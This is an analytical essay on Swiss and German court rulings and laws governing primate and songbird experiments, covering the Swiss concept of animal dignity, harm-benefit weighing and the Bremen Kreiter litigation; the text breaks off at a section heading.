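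Neither judgment rules out a project that promises basic knowledge of great importance from the experiment itself, or one that places a much lighter burden on the animals. Either would differ from the two refused projects. The learning project could probably deliver its results, but the court did not consider them important enough. The neocortex project aimed at something important but could not deliver it within any foreseeable time.

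In 2010 Sprecher thought it was too early to tell whether permit practice would change. She wondered whether drug companies would also have to show a realistic chance of success before using primates, given that between half and three quarters of late-stage drug trials fail. Most of the 345 primates used in Swiss experiments in 2008 were in industry, and only about 30 percent of the experiments on primates were basic research. She expected little change for safety tests required by law.

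Researchers also had some influence over what would count as a benefit. A later paper, Kantonsrat Zürich, interpreted the administrative court's 2008 judgment as indirectly inviting scientists to develop their own criteria for measuring benefit. The health directorate had already asked the University of Zurich and ETH Zurich in December 2007 to draw up a policy on animal experiments, and the heads of both institutions had a joint paper to consider in September 2008.

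The latitude that helped to defeat the two projects could also favour a permit. Der Bund's *Zürcher Forscher dürfen Versuche an Affen durchführen* (2017) reported that the Zurich administrative court had dismissed a challenge that year to new brain experiments on two or three rhesus monkeys at the same institute. Tier im Recht considered the methods almost identical to those of the earlier projects.

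## What does the dignity of creatures add to protection from suffering?

Since 2008, Swiss law has used the dignity of creatures to require people to justify some ways of treating an animal even if it feels no pain, fear or distress. These include humiliating it, greatly changing its appearance or abilities, and using it excessively as an instrument. But human interests can outweigh this dignity, and the concept by itself probably did not change the outcome for the Zurich monkeys in 2009.

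### From gene technology to every use of animals

The canton of Aargau's constitution of 1980 guarantees the freedom of teaching and research and requires both to respect the dignity of creatures. Switzerland added the phrase to its Federal Constitution in 1992, in an article on gene technology that is now Article 120.

The Constitution had contained a general animal protection clause since 1973, so animals did not need the article on the dignity of creatures to be protected against cruelty. In *Legal Protection of Animal Dignity in Switzerland*, Bolliger (2016) sees the article as new because it gives animals a moral value whether or not they can feel. Bolliger is an animal lawyer who spent ten years on Zurich's animal experiments commission. The article's wording supports his view, since it also covers plants.

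The article did not define this dignity. Before the Animal Welfare Act was revised, the Federal Veterinary Office put the question to the federal ethics committee (ECNH in English, EKAH in German) and the federal committee on animal experiments (SCAE), the two advisory bodies that later reported on primate research. Their joint answer, *The Dignity of Animals* (2001), equated dignity with an animal's inherent value, which people respect by taking its characteristics, needs and behaviour seriously for the animal's own sake.

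The committees thought the existing ban on unjustified pain, suffering, harm and fear already covered much of what respecting an animal's dignity requires. They proposed discussing three further wrongs: interfering with an animal's appearance, humiliating it, and instrumentalising it excessively (treating it too much as a mere means). The SCAE wanted to treat interference with an animal's abilities the same way as interference with its appearance.

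Parliament defined the dignity of animals in Article 3 of the revised Swiss Animal Welfare Act. People burden an animal if they cause it pain, suffering, harm or fear, humiliate it, interfere profoundly with its appearance or abilities, or instrumentalise it excessively. They disregard its dignity only if no overriding interest justifies the burden. Suffering is therefore one of several burdens that can amount to disregard for an animal's dignity.

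ECNH and SCAE illustrated the weighing with two hairless animals. Breeders produce hairless cats as pets. The cats lose heat, get sunburnt and cannot groom themselves normally, and the argument that people with allergies can keep them is weak because other pets cause no allergies. Laboratories keep hairless mice to study immune deficiency, since the mice have incomplete immune systems. These mice live in sterile conditions and mostly stay healthy. The committees found the human interest much stronger for the mice than for the cats, and the damage to the animals apparently smaller.

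In most accounts, human dignity rules out this kind of trade-off. No discovery about the visual cortex would justify locking an unwilling person's head in place for a year of recordings. EKAH's *Forschung an Primaten*, the committees' 2006 report on primate research, describes the view that only humans have non-negotiable dignity. Swiss law grants animals dignity too, but other interests can outweigh it.

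The committees required, at a minimum, that the animal's interests be weighed. In their view, anyone who fails to do so because they take it for granted that human interests come first disregards the animal's dignity. They also called for an outright ban on genetically modified pets and on genetically modified animals produced only for luxury goods, because they considered the human interests involved too slight.

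### One macaque with a head holder

The list below applies the definition to one of the four monkeys in the learning project. Neither court that ruled on the project drew up such a list, and the entries in the right-hand column are debatable.

| What happens to the monkey | Suffering, harm or fear | Wrong that the monkey need not feel |
|---|---|---|
| Two operations under anaesthesia | Pain and poor condition afterwards, from which it largely recovers | None beyond the implants themselves |
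| Restricted water on working days | Thirst | Use of a vital need to make it cooperate |
| Hours in the chair with its head locked | Impaired general condition | Possibly humiliation |
| A head holder and recording chamber that stay on its skull | Only if they hurt or hinder it | Possibly a profound change to its appearance |
| Up to two years of use, then a painless death | None from the killing itself | Possibly excessive instrumentalisation |

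Everything in the middle column enters the weighing through the severity grade. It is less clear how the right-hand column enters it. Under the old Act, the Verwaltungsgericht des Kantons Zürich held that humiliation, changes to appearance and instrumentalisation counted at least when they resulted in suffering or a similar burden, which probably meant that the animal had to perceive them. The court doubted that they could count in other cases before the revised Act came into force, but left the question open. If they could not, a bolt whose wound had healed and that no longer bothered the monkey would have added nothing to the harm.

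The revised Act also limits experiments that may disregard an animal's dignity "in another way" to what is indispensable, according to a 2015 summary by the Regierungsrat des Kantons Zürich. However, Article 19(4), the rule on weighing harm against knowledge, still lists only pain, suffering, harm and fear. An authority that wants to count the bolt as a wrong in itself therefore has to rely on the general definition in Article 3.

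It could also include such wrongs in the severity grade. EKAH's *Kriterien der Güterabwägung*, a presentation on the ethics committee's website, contains a proposal of this kind for a form of deprivation that had so far counted as grade 2. Under the heading of excessive instrumentalisation, the authority would ask how badly the experiment damages the animal's interest in its own existence, meaning its ability to cope successfully with its surroundings. The proposal would lead to a reassessment of the grades for non-invasive experiments, especially on primates.

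Of the wrongs that the dignity of creatures adds to suffering, excessive instrumentalisation most plausibly applies to the macaque. The committees called humiliation a very human-centred category and in practice related it mainly to how people keep animals. The implants do alter the monkey's appearance, but the committees' examples of altered appearance were mostly extreme breeds, such as goldfish with fluid-filled sacs under their eyes.

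Every laboratory animal is used as an instrument to some extent, so the difficulty is deciding when that use is "excessive". To help judge this, ECNH and SCAE advised using as few animals as possible and considering an animal's interest in developing, staying alive and reproducing, even if it is not conscious of that interest. The learning project needed only four monkeys, but the researchers would have decided when each one drank, where it looked and when it died, which would have left little room for the interests the committees described.

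The concept makes the most difference for an animal that feels nothing. In one part of the neocortex project, the researchers would have anaesthetised monkeys, spent three hours removing brain tissue and killed them before they woke. There is very little to object to under a test based only on suffering. If the test includes instrumentalisation, reviewers still have to ask whether the tissue justifies using and killing a monkey. The Bundesgericht counted the large number of monkeys against this project. Using more animals does not make any one of them suffer more, so this objection fits the committees' idea of instrumentalisation well, though the judges did not make the connection.

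### Did dignity decide the 2009 cases?

Zurich's animal experiments commission wanted dignity to count in the weighing of interests, or even earlier, in the severity grade. The Verwaltungsgericht des Kantons Zürich agreed that the dignity of creatures applies to animal experiments and accepted it as a reason to weigh the animals' welfare, but refused to count dignity again as a separate interest. Parliament had deliberately left the weighing open, and the court thought it wrong to always favour one constitutional principle over the others.

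In saying this, the court rejected a 1996 expert opinion by Ina Praetorius and Peter Saladin, who had called dignity a considerable additional weight on the animals' side. The court also said that dignity was not relevant to its decision. The health directorate had mentioned dignity when it set out the law, but not when it weighed the interests.

The Bundesgericht then held that the dignity of creatures requires people to think about and value other living beings, at least in some respects, as they do humans. It gave the dignity of primates particular weight. The lower court had refused to take this approach, and the Bundesgericht did not discuss the disagreement.

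This passage is the best evidence that dignity was decisive. The judges had just explained that low benefit and high burden did not settle the matter, so their decision had to rest on something else. In the neocortex case, the Bundesgericht based its conclusion on all the additional arguments together: closeness to humans, dignity and the number of monkeys. In the learning case, however, the concluding sentence refers only to the monkeys' very special closeness to humans.

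On the opposite reading, the animals' suffering and the uncertain benefit were enough to decide the case, and dignity made no difference. The decisions of the two cantonal bodies partly support this, since they reached the same result without relying on dignity. But these bodies too gave the monkeys' interests more weight because monkeys are close to humans.

Closeness to humans explains the outcome better than either reading. The argument from closeness would still have supported both refusals without the passage on dignity. Dignity alone could not explain why a monkey deserves more protection than a cat, since cats have dignity too. The commission challenged the neocortex permit for the monkeys but not for the cats.

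Dignity may still have influenced the cases indirectly. The Verwaltungsgericht des Kantons Zürich observed that the ranking of species seems to rest on intelligence and kinship with humans as well as on the capacity to suffer, and it saw links between this ethical ranking and the dignity of creatures. The health directorate had taken the special position of primates from the 2006 report, in which the committees urged authorities to permit primate experiments only with the greatest restraint. According to EKAH's *Primaten* (2011), the ethics committee saw that report partly as a more concrete version of its 2001 paper on dignity, so the concept had helped to shape the advice the directorate relied on.

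But if dignity is the inherent worth of every creature, it is not obvious why similarity to humans should increase it. The court noted that Praetorius and Saladin had used dignity to question the ranking of species. ECNH and SCAE thought an authority may give a vertebrate's interests more weight than an insect's without denying that the insect has inherent value. They left open whether apes, and possibly all primates, need special rules beyond the Animal Welfare Act.

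### Fellow creatures in German law

Germany has no dignity clause for animals. Section 1 of its Animal Welfare Act instead bases protection on human responsibility for the animal as a fellow creature, and Article 20a of the Basic Law makes animal protection a state objective. Bolliger counts Germany among the few countries whose constitutions protect the interests of individual animals.

The moral starting point is much the same in both countries. The Bundesgericht wrote that the old Swiss Act, which did not expressly recognise dignity, already contained the beginnings of the idea that people should protect animals for their own sake. It also cited an earlier Swiss decision that called the animal a fellow creature.

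German law has no equivalent of the Swiss list of wrongs that count even if the animal does not feel them. Its harm-benefit analysis covers pain, suffering and harm. An official in Bremen who objects to a monkey being used as an instrument for years would have to show that this causes the monkey suffering or harm, or argue that the words "ethically justifiable" include other wrongs. But the German Act is broader in one respect, because its purpose clause protects animals' lives as well as their well-being. Bolliger still lists the protection of life among the reforms that Swiss law needs.

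### Too vague, or empty once weighed?

Critics have good evidence that the dignity of creatures is a vague concept. The Verwaltungsgericht des Kantons Zürich conceded in 2008 that the concept's content was still poorly defined. The French version of the Constitution refers to the integrity of living organisms instead of their dignity, and ECNH and SCAE found "integrity" unclear and not at all equivalent to "dignity". Politicians who supported the Zurich projects objected in 2007 that many ethicists disputed the commission's use of the concept.

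The Zurich researchers argued that the dignity of creatures did not apply to their experiments because the Constitution mentions it only in connection with gene technology. The Verwaltungsgericht des Kantons Zürich replied that the phrase expresses a basic view of how humans should relate to animals, which cannot be limited to one area of law. It found that legal writers were unanimous on this point.

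Animal Research Tomorrow, an organisation that speaks for researchers, takes a more moderate position. It wants lawyers to keep animal dignity distinct from human dignity, since the Act allows people to override animal dignity with good reason. It also wants them to interpret the constitutional clause in relation to the field concerned. It adds that the law must not exclude basic research in principle, but that calling a project basic research does not justify using animals.

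Little of this conflicts with what the committees wrote. They too distinguished animal from human dignity and weighed interests differently according to purpose. Animal Research Tomorrow disagrees with them in calling the ranking of higher and lower animals scientifically uncertain and in arguing that a trainable animal may feel less stress than one that cannot learn the routine. Trainable animals may well feel less stress, but training a macaque to accept the chair also makes it a better instrument, so the objection from dignity can remain even if the animal suffers less.

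A more serious criticism is that dignity adds nothing once authorities weigh it. Under Article 3, people disregard an animal's dignity only if the burden they impose is unjustified. An authority that finds an experiment proportionate has by definition also found that it respects the animal's dignity. The concept does not determine how much a monkey's interests should count. Even the animal lawyer Bolliger (2008), in *Güterabwägung im Tierversuch aus rechtlicher Sicht*, wrote shortly before the revised Act came into force that it would bring no decisive changes to the weighing.

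According to the committees' paper, dignity obliges people to weigh interests even where they might otherwise see nothing to weigh, as with an animal under anaesthesia or a harmless but drastic change to its body. It does not determine how much weight each interest gets. Bolliger likewise calls the concept a milestone, because it protects animals from more than physical and mental stress. He concedes that it has not fundamentally changed how the Swiss treat animals in practice, which he blames on inconsistent laws and timid enforcement. He also complains that many essential questions never come up.

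The concept of dignity would be clearly tested if an authority refused an experiment that caused almost no suffering, on the ground that it used the animal too much as a mere means. The 2009 cases could not provide this test, because both projects were rated at least severity grade 2 and the judges never said which of the monkeys' burdens, if any, violated their dignity without making them suffer.

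## What has Swiss law allowed since 2009?

The 2009 rulings interrupted macaque research in Zurich but did not end it. In 2017 the cantonal administrative court upheld a permit for new macaque experiments at the Institute of Neuroinformatics. In 2022 the court prohibited a songbird experiment at the same institute because the authorities had credited the experiment with benefits that only a larger research programme could deliver.

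### Macaques return to Zurich

Zurich's universities did not treat the 2009 judgments as a ban, and in 2012 they joined the University of Fribourg in founding the Swiss Non-Human Primates Competence Center for Research. According to the University of Zurich, the centre trains all researchers and animal keepers who work with primates in Switzerland and gives every Swiss university access to its facilities and expertise.

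The next macaque project in Zurich concerned the prefrontal cortex, which probably handles decisions, working memory and cognitive control. Valerio Mante led it, according to Handelszeitung's *«Fehlurteil»: Tierschutz kritisiert Zürcher Gericht* (2017). The Verwaltungsgericht des Kantons Zürich's *VB.2016.00048* (2017) describes the plan. Two monkeys would go through the familiar routine with head holder, primate chair and rewards of drink, but would solve visual tasks in which the correct response depends on the context. In a second operation, the team would implant arrays of small electrodes to record from groups of nerve cells. The researchers hoped the results would eventually help treat disorders such as schizophrenia.

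The animal experiments commission supported the project by seven votes to four in June 2014, and the veterinary office granted the permit in July. The commission's three representatives of animal protection organisations appealed, according to the Limmattaler Zeitung's *Affenversuche von Uni und ETH* (2017). The cantonal government rejected their appeal in December 2015, and they took the case to the administrative court. Forschung für Leben (2016), an organisation that campaigns for biomedical research, feared that all monkey experiments would move abroad. Der Bund reported that the two universities could not carry out any monkey experiments during the dispute, and that the converted indoor enclosure stood empty.

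The permit required the researchers to get further consent from the veterinary office before using a third monkey as a reserve, operating again to put electrodes into the other half of an animal's brain, or giving a monkey less than the approved daily minimum of fluid. Consent to another operation would depend on the animal's condition. The court included all these possible burdens in its assessment. It saw no sense in repeating the whole harm-benefit analysis after the monkeys had gone through surgery and months of training.

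To judge the burden, the court compared the project with the learning project that had failed in 2009.

| | Learning project | Mante's project |
|---|---|---|
| Monkeys | 4 | 2, possibly a third |
| Training and recording | Up to 24 months | 26 to 32 months, not counting breaks |
| Average session | 2.5 to 3 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Minimum daily fluid per kilogram of body weight | 40 ml | 20 ml |
| Access to the brain | Recording chamber over a lasting opening in the skull | Implanted arrays, no chamber |
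| Way into the chair | Staff use a pole and collar | The monkey moves into it by itself |

The court concluded that Mante's monkeys would be somewhat better off overall, although the commission had again chosen severity grade 3, this time by six votes to five. The court's comparison is weakest on thirst. It admitted that the lower fluid minimum, 20 millilitres instead of 40, was a greater burden, but discounted the difference because 40 had proved too generous to make monkeys work. It reasoned that the new limit would produce only the pressure that researchers had expected from the old one. This reasoning relies on what the earlier team expected, even though a monkey kept at 20 millilitres is thirstier than one kept at 40.

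The court was less receptive to the researchers' argument that extra months of the experiment do not increase the burden, since monkeys get used to the routine. Their evidence included an opinion from the German Primate Centre, on which a Bremen court had partly relied in 2012. The Zurich judges answered that this reasoning would erase the distinction between short and long burdens and treat a burden the animal had got used to as no burden at all. They declined to follow the Bremen ruling because Swiss practice grades each procedure by a value judgment and does not depend on the animals' behaviour and blood tests.

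The case also tested what the dignity of creatures adds under the revised Act. The judges conceded that the researchers build trust with the monkeys to train them to act against their own interests. They accepted that restricting water, implanting a head holder and exploiting the monkeys' intelligence all instrumentalise the animals. But they did not find this excessive, because training and experiments do not fill the monkeys' whole lives and their housing otherwise suits the species. They feared that a lower threshold would lead authorities to regularly count the same burden twice, as suffering and as a violation of dignity. Under the judges' standard, dignity adds little protection for macaques in research, since few projects are likely to take over more of a monkey's life than one that lasts over two years.

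In the final weighing, the court rated the benefit as at least equal to that of the learning project and the burden as somewhat smaller, but it did not claim that these differences compelled the opposite result. It explained that judges can only provide a framework where the law leaves the weighing open, and that the earlier courts had upheld a refusal within that framework. Now the court was upholding a permit that the commission had recommended. On this reading, the Bundesgericht set no absolute limits in 2009, and one of two very similar experiments can be approved and the other refused, depending on how the commission and the authorities lean.

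Tier im Recht called the judgment a dramatic step backwards. Writing for the same foundation, Gerritsen and Rüttimann (2017) argued in *Bedenkliches Urteil* that the court had disregarded the Bundesgericht's case law and created considerable legal uncertainty. They have a point about the uncertainty, because researchers and animal protection groups can no longer infer from the 2009 cases what a commission may accept. Their claim that the court disregarded the case law is weaker, because the Bundesgericht had itself stressed the authorities' latitude and the weight of the commission's advice. The three commission members could not ask the Bundesgericht to clarify because they had no right to appeal to it.

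Mante's team planned to choose monkeys from a recognised breeder and introduce them to their tasks through play. According to Handelszeitung, the experiments could start in autumn 2017 at the earliest. The University of Zurich has since presented three male macaques on its website, Charles, Max and Paul, who came from a research institute in the Netherlands. Paul had learned to take part in behavioural experiments, for which he travelled from the enclosure to the laboratory in a transfer box and received a treat. The permit was also for three animals, so these may well be Mante's monkeys. But the university doesn't mention any recordings from their brains, and it is unclear how far the project had got by 2026.

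In 2020, primates accounted for 0.03 percent of animal testing in Switzerland, and researchers used almost 19 percent fewer of them than in 2019.

### The zebra finches

The songbird case, *VB.2021.00276* (Verwaltungsgericht des Kantons Zürich, 2022), concerned a 2018 application to use 136 zebra finches. The researchers wanted to understand how a brain region called the HVC plans, prepares and produces song. Parallel experiments had since shown that nerve cells there are active before and during singing. This activity might be the planning signal itself, or other cells might receive it and do the planning. To find out, the team wanted to interfere with the cells and observe the effect on the song.

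The method, optogenetics, makes nerve cells produce light-sensitive proteins so that light can switch the cells on or off. In a first operation on 72 male birds, the researchers would open the skull, inject a virus carrying the genetic material for these proteins and implant a glass fibre for the light. The birds would later spend ten days attached by the head to a cable, with sessions of eight or nine hours a day. The light pulses would total no more than 100 seconds a day. The birds would then get used to carrying a small backpack before a second operation, in which the researchers would place a tube in an air sac and electrodes in the muscles of the vocal organ. The birds would spend another ten days on the cable, and the researchers would then kill them, 33 to 75 days after the start.

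Another 36 males, the control group, would go through the same procedures without the light-sensitive proteins. The remaining 28 birds were females, which would keep the males company and survive. The researchers expected usable data from only about half of the males.

The applicant rated the experiment's severity as grade 2 at most, but the commission and the veterinary office chose grade 3. The office approved it in March 2019, on the condition that the team first test the procedure on no more than four birds. Three commission members appealed, lost before the health directorate and went to the administrative court. The judges agreed with the directorate that the total burden belonged at the very bottom of grade 3. On their own, the cramped housing and the cable were each only grade 1, and proper anaesthesia and painkillers would limit the pain of surgery.

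The commission members argued that a wireless implant would spare the birds the cable. The court clarified that someone who challenges a permit need only make it plausible that a gentler method would work, and the applicant must then show why it would not. A device that becomes available during the appeal also counts. The applicant met this burden by showing that existing wireless devices could not recognise a song and trigger the light in response, or measure the pressure in the air sacs. The developer of one such device confirmed that it was unsuitable.

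The court did not decide the finch case on dignity either. In the macaque case, it had found that a metal pin two centimetres long did not disfigure a monkey with an average body length of 53 centimetres. It noted that the finches' implants were clearly more prominent relative to their bodies, but left open whether they disfigured the birds, because the permit failed for another reason.

That reason was the expected benefit. Eight members of the commission had scored it 8 out of 10, and three had scored it 3 or slightly more. The majority hoped to learn about human speech as well as birdsong, and the health directorate mentioned stuttering, whose causes nobody can yet treat. Both gave great weight to support from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded the international project that included the experiment. The authorities had scored the benefit at 8 and the burden at 7.

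The court did not object to using the NIH's opinion as evidence of scientific quality. But the NIH had assessed the whole project, in which three professors and their teams would combine optogenetics with two other methods, using additional animals. The authorities had thus weighed the knowledge from a chain of experiments against the suffering in only one of them. Relying on the Bundesgericht's 2009 rule, the court found that they should have counted only the answer to the specific question about the planning signal, whose value nobody had assessed.

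The court found a similar mistake in the treatment of medical use. The judges thought it quite plausible that findings from finches would carry over to people, but the authorities had again failed to separate the experiment from the larger project, and neither the application nor the directorate's decision gave any time frame for a clinical application. The court held that basic research can in principle justify even a very severe burden, but that the threshold is then very high. Since the authorities had clearly overrated the benefit and their margin was only one point, the court declared the experiment disproportionate and refused the permit.

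One of the three judges and the court clerk dissented, and the judgment includes their opinion. They noted that nothing in the files showed that the commission had rated the knowledge so highly only because the NIH supported the whole project. Its experts might have found the narrower question important too. The dissenters also thought the majority had in effect made the permit conditional on a timetable for clinical use, although the ordinance accepts new knowledge about basic life processes as an aim in itself. Finches also lack the closeness to humans that mattered so much in 2009.

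The dissent exposes a gap in the majority's reasoning. The majority never said how many points the narrower benefit deserved, so it could not show that it deserved fewer than seven. The majority could have sent the case back for a new assessment, which the commission members had requested as a fallback.

The result is also hard to reconcile with the macaque ruling, in which other judges of the same court had accepted an indirect and undated hope of new therapies. One difference is that the commission had known and discussed the Bundesgericht's case law when it voted on Mante's project, whereas the court found no sign that the authorities had considered it for the finches. Another is that some of the experts who supported Mante had explained why they expected a benefit from his particular experiment. But a treatment for schizophrenia would also require much more research after that experiment,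 so the court seems to have applied a stricter standard to the birds than to the monkeys.

ETH accepted the decision, according to Walser's *Zebrafinken müssen keine tagelangen Experimente über sich ergehen lassen* (2023), so the Bundesgericht had no opportunity to resolve the tension. In *Verwaltungsgericht verbietet umstrittene Hirnforschung an Zebrafinken* (2023), Zürcher Tierschutz hoped that the ruling would influence other research groups, commissions and permit authorities.

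### One experiment at a time

The rule on benefits is hard on basic research, as an invented example shows. Suppose that ten experiments together lead to a treatment for stuttering worth 100 points, and that each experiment causes 5 points of harm. (The law has no such units.) The series causes 50 points of harm for a benefit of 100, so it looks worthwhile. But if the first experiment only settles a small question worth 2 points, the authority must refuse it, and the researchers never reach the treatment.

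Crediting every experiment with the full benefit would be no better. Each would pass, with 100 points of benefit against 5 of harm. Each would still pass if it caused 30 points of harm, although the ten experiments together would then cause 300 points of harm for a benefit of 100. The authority would have counted the benefit of the same treatment ten times, which is the distortion the Zurich court wanted to prevent.

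A compromise would be to credit each experiment with a share of the later benefit, reduced by the risk that the series fails. If the shares were 10 points each and there were no risk of failure, an experiment that causes 5 points of harm would pass and one that causes 30 would not. But scientists rarely know at the start how many steps they will need or what each will contribute, especially in basic research.

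The dissenting judge objected that the importance of basic research can hardly be judged without its context. An experiment on the HVC matters because of what other experiments have found and what later ones can do with the answer. The majority objected that the whole project had been assessed instead of the experiment, but it did not forbid authorities to consider this context. An applicant can therefore still argue that a particular answer is valuable because much other work depends on it, but has to make that case for the answer itself.

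The Zurich legal researchers Stoykova and Lüthi defend the ruling in *Swiss Court Prohibits Zebra Finch Experiment* (2024). They argue that every later experiment in a series will need its own permit and harm-benefit analysis, so counting its benefit in advance unfairly favours research. In their view, anyone who wants different rules for basic research should try to change the law through the democratic process. This is a good answer to the complaint that the judges invented an obstacle, since the judges were following a precedent. It does not answer the objection that the precedent undervalues early experiments, which is a reason for parliament to reconsider the rule.

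The outcome could affect many experiments. Lüthi, Stoykova and Michel (2024) report in *Animal Experimentation in Basic Research* that basic research accounted for nearly 60 percent of Swiss animal experiments in 2022 and almost 80 percent of the most severe ones. But few permits are likely to face the same scrutiny. Stoykova and Lüthi note that Zurich is the only canton where commission members can appeal. If an authority in Bern or Basel credits an experiment with the benefits of a whole programme, nobody who objects on the animals' behalf can take the permit to court.

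### What the voters refused

Swiss voters have rejected much stricter limits than those the courts have set. On 13 February 2022, 79.1 percent voted against a popular initiative to ban all experiments on animals and humans, as well as the import of new products developed through such experiments. The initiative failed in every canton.

On the same day, the canton of Basel-Stadt, home to large drug companies, voted on whether to give non-human primates a constitutional right to life and to bodily and mental integrity. Campaigners had launched the initiative in 2016. Opponents argued that a canton could not create such rights, and the dispute over the initiative's validity lasted three years. Blattner and Fasel, who helped draft the initiative and advised its supporters, recount the dispute in *The Swiss Primate Case* (2021). The canton's constitutional court ruled in 2019 that cantons may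 "expand the circle of rights holders beyond the anthropological barrier", but added that authorities would have to weigh the new rights against research freedom. In September 2020 the Bundesgericht confirmed that the initiative was valid and had to go to a vote. Basel-Stadt's voters rejected it, with 74.7 percent voting no.

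## Why did the German courts overturn Bremen's refusal of 2008?

The courts overturned the refusal because the Animal Welfare Act gives researchers who meet its conditions a right to a permit, and the Higher Administrative Court found in December 2012 that Andreas Kreiter had met them. It rated the burden on his monkeys as moderate at most and his research as highly important. The judges also did not accept Bremen's argument that a change in public morality was a legal ground for refusing a permit.

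### The politicians decide first

Bremen's health authority had approved Kreiter's experiments in 1998, 2001 and 2005, and the last permit ran until 30 November 2008. On 20 March 2007 the governing Social Democrats and Christian Democrats asked the Bremen parliament to commit to an orderly exit from invasive experiments on macaques. Parliament agreed two days later and adopted a Green amendment that set 2008 as the target. It also asked the city government to report, with the help of an expert commission, on how the exit could work.

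The Social Democrats then formed a new government with the Greens. In their coalition agreement of 17 June 2007, the two parties promised to carry out the resolution unchanged. According to the Verwaltungsgericht Bremen, the expert commission evaluated Kreiter's project the next day, and its specialists thought well of the research. Parliament and the coalition had therefore decided to end the experiments before hearing from the experts.

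Neither the state parliament nor the coalition agreement could end the experiments directly, because a state parliament cannot amend the federal Animal Welfare Act and a coalition agreement does not bind researchers. To refuse the permit, the health authority needed a reason within the Act, and it argued that the experiments were not ethically justifiable.

Kreiter applied for a new permit in June 2008. When the authority told him in early October that it meant to refuse, he replied that neither the Act nor his methods had changed in any relevant way since 2005, and that a refusal based on a mere claim about changed values in society was arbitrary. The authority refused anyway on 15 October. It thought he had underestimated the burden on the animals by ignoring how long the experiments lasted and how their burdens added up. In its view, basic neurobiological knowledge could not justify so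 much suffering in animals so close to humans.

Kreiter lodged an objection, which the authority rejected on 11 August 2009, this time giving much longer reasons. It conceded that the project had a lawful purpose, needed primates and was likely to produce important findings. But it concluded that procedures that were each moderately burdensome became a considerable burden for the animals when combined over a long time. It considered this burden very likely or even certain, whereas nobody knew whether the research would ever be useful. The authority also argued that the longer the work took, the more likely other groups were to achieve the hoped-for medical benefit first. Finally, it cited the change in society's moral views.

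Apart from the point about public morality, this argument is close to the reasoning of the Zurich health directorate, which the Swiss Bundesgericht upheld eight weeks later. The argument failed in Bremen because the German courts read their statute as giving basic research a higher value and left the authority no latitude.

### Experiments under court orders

Without a permit, Kreiter would have had to stop in November 2008. The authority tolerated the experiments for a few more weeks while he asked for an interim order, and the Verwaltungsgericht Bremen (2008) granted one on 19 December. The judges could not predict who would win the main case because both the law and the facts about the monkeys' suffering were unclear. They therefore weighed the consequences, comparing the damage that two possible mistakes would cause.

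Stopping research that later turned out to be lawful would cause staff to leave, outside funding to lapse, and running projects to end without a result. It would also interrupt the monkeys' training, and some measurements would lose their value. Kreiter's group had eleven scientists, eight of them doctoral students, and he put the funding at risk in Bremen at about 1.17 million euros. Allowing experiments that later turned out to be unlawful would subject the animals to pain, suffering or harm that no judgment could undo, which the court also considered serious.

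Both kinds of damage were irreversible, so the court had to weigh other factors. It held that research freedom gave Kreiter's request special weight. It added that the authority had repeatedly approved essentially the same project, and that nobody had objected to it in the six years since animal protection entered the Basic Law. This reasoning favours established researchers. The judges noted that a first application would be a different matter, because someone who has not yet started loses less by waiting.

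The order limited Kreiter to 28 macaques, the average number in 2008, and was to expire two months after the decision on his objection. On the day it expired, the Verwaltungsgericht Bremen (2009) extended the permission. After its main judgment in 2010, the court issued a further order allowing the experiments to continue until 30 November 2011, according to the DRZE. The higher court made an interim ruling a week before that date. The Verwaltungsgericht Bremen noted in 2026 that Kreiter had gone to court repeatedly to continue his experiments without interruption.

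### May 2010: the authority must decide again

The administrative court had told both sides in its first interim order to use the objection procedure to settle the disputed facts. They met twice in early 2009 to draft questions for a joint expert report, but could not agree. The authority then commissioned three opinions of its own and did not show them to Kreiter before it decided. The judges visited the laboratory in April 2010, and on 28 May they set aside the refusal and ordered the authority to decide again.

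The first legal issue was whether the authority could refuse a permit to a researcher who met every condition. Bremen argued that the Act prohibits animal experiments in principle and merely lets officials make exceptions. The wording gave this some support, because the old section 8(3) provided that the authority "may" grant a permit "only if" certain conditions are met, and did not expressly oblige it to grant one. The Verwaltungsgericht Bremen nevertheless treated the permit as a bound decision, meaning that the authority had to grant it if the conditions were met. The court reasoned that freedom of research would otherwise depend on officials' discretion.

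The history of the Act supported the same reading. In the 1980s the Social Democrats proposed a general ban with exceptions, but the federal parliament did not adopt it. Parliament did write that experiments for developing tobacco products were "prohibited in principle", and it would have been natural to use those words for research too if it had wanted the same rule. In the court's view, the state objective of animal protection did not make the permit discretionary either, because parliament itself has to draw the line between science and animal protection and cannot leave this to an official. The court cited the 2008 judgment on the learning project, in which the Zurich administrative court took the same view of Swiss law. The bound decision therefore does not explain why the two countries' courts reached different results.

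The court held that the authority could examine the substance of Kreiter's argument, not just its coherence. A researcher must make his case in line with the current state of science, and the authority must follow his reasoning and, if necessary, have experts verify it. In an earlier permit procedure, for example, the authority had insisted that a magnetic resonance scanner be bought as an alternative method. The court applied this standard to suffering and scientific importance as well as to alternatives.

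The court then tested the refusal with a scheme from planning law. Under this scheme, an authority errs if it fails to weigh the interests at all, overlooks one, misjudges the weight of one, or balances them disproportionately. The judges found the last three faults. The authority had not established what the monkeys experienced, since none of its experts had seen the animals or the laboratory records. Two days before the judgment, it had issued a supplement that rated the importance of the research as high but not "outstanding". It had no expert opinion to support this rating and, according to an internal note of February 2009, had not previously disputed the value of the research.

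The word "outstanding" came from a second sentence in the old section 7(3). If an experiment caused considerable pain or suffering that lasted or recurred, the expected results had to be of outstanding importance for essential human or animal needs, including the solution of scientific problems. The court concluded from this sentence that the Act set no absolute limit on suffering, and that even severe suffering could be lawful for the sake of purely scientific knowledge. It also concluded that outstanding importance was not enough by itself, because the authority still had to weigh it with particular care against the burden on the animals.

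On this basis the court rejected Bremen's treatment of basic research. Parliament had listed basic research as a lawful purpose alongside medical research, and according to the explanatory notes to the 1986 reform, applied research would hardly be possible without it. An authority could not undo that decision at the weighing stage by counting a project's lack of practical use against it. Nor could it count uncertainty about when results would arrive, since almost no basic research could pass such a test. The Bundesgericht, by contrast, had derived a ranking from the Swiss ordinance that put basic knowledge last.

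The German court wrote that high-quality basic research does not, in principle, require comparing the suffering it causes with the suffering it may one day prevent, because parliament had given such research a cultural value of its own. A person who cares only about reducing suffering will find this position hard to accept. The value of the knowledge must still outweigh the harm to the animals, but the Act provides no way to measure that value.

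Kreiter had asked for the permit itself but did not get it. When an authority has no discretion over a decision, a court normally has to establish the facts and rule on the claim. The judges made an exception because the scientific facts were complex and almost all of them were missing. Bremen accepted that the 2005 permit had been lawful and could not show what had changed since. The court thought this might justify a permit without further inquiry, but considered research freedom and animal protection too important to decide the case on that basis.

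### December 2012: the refusal was unlawful

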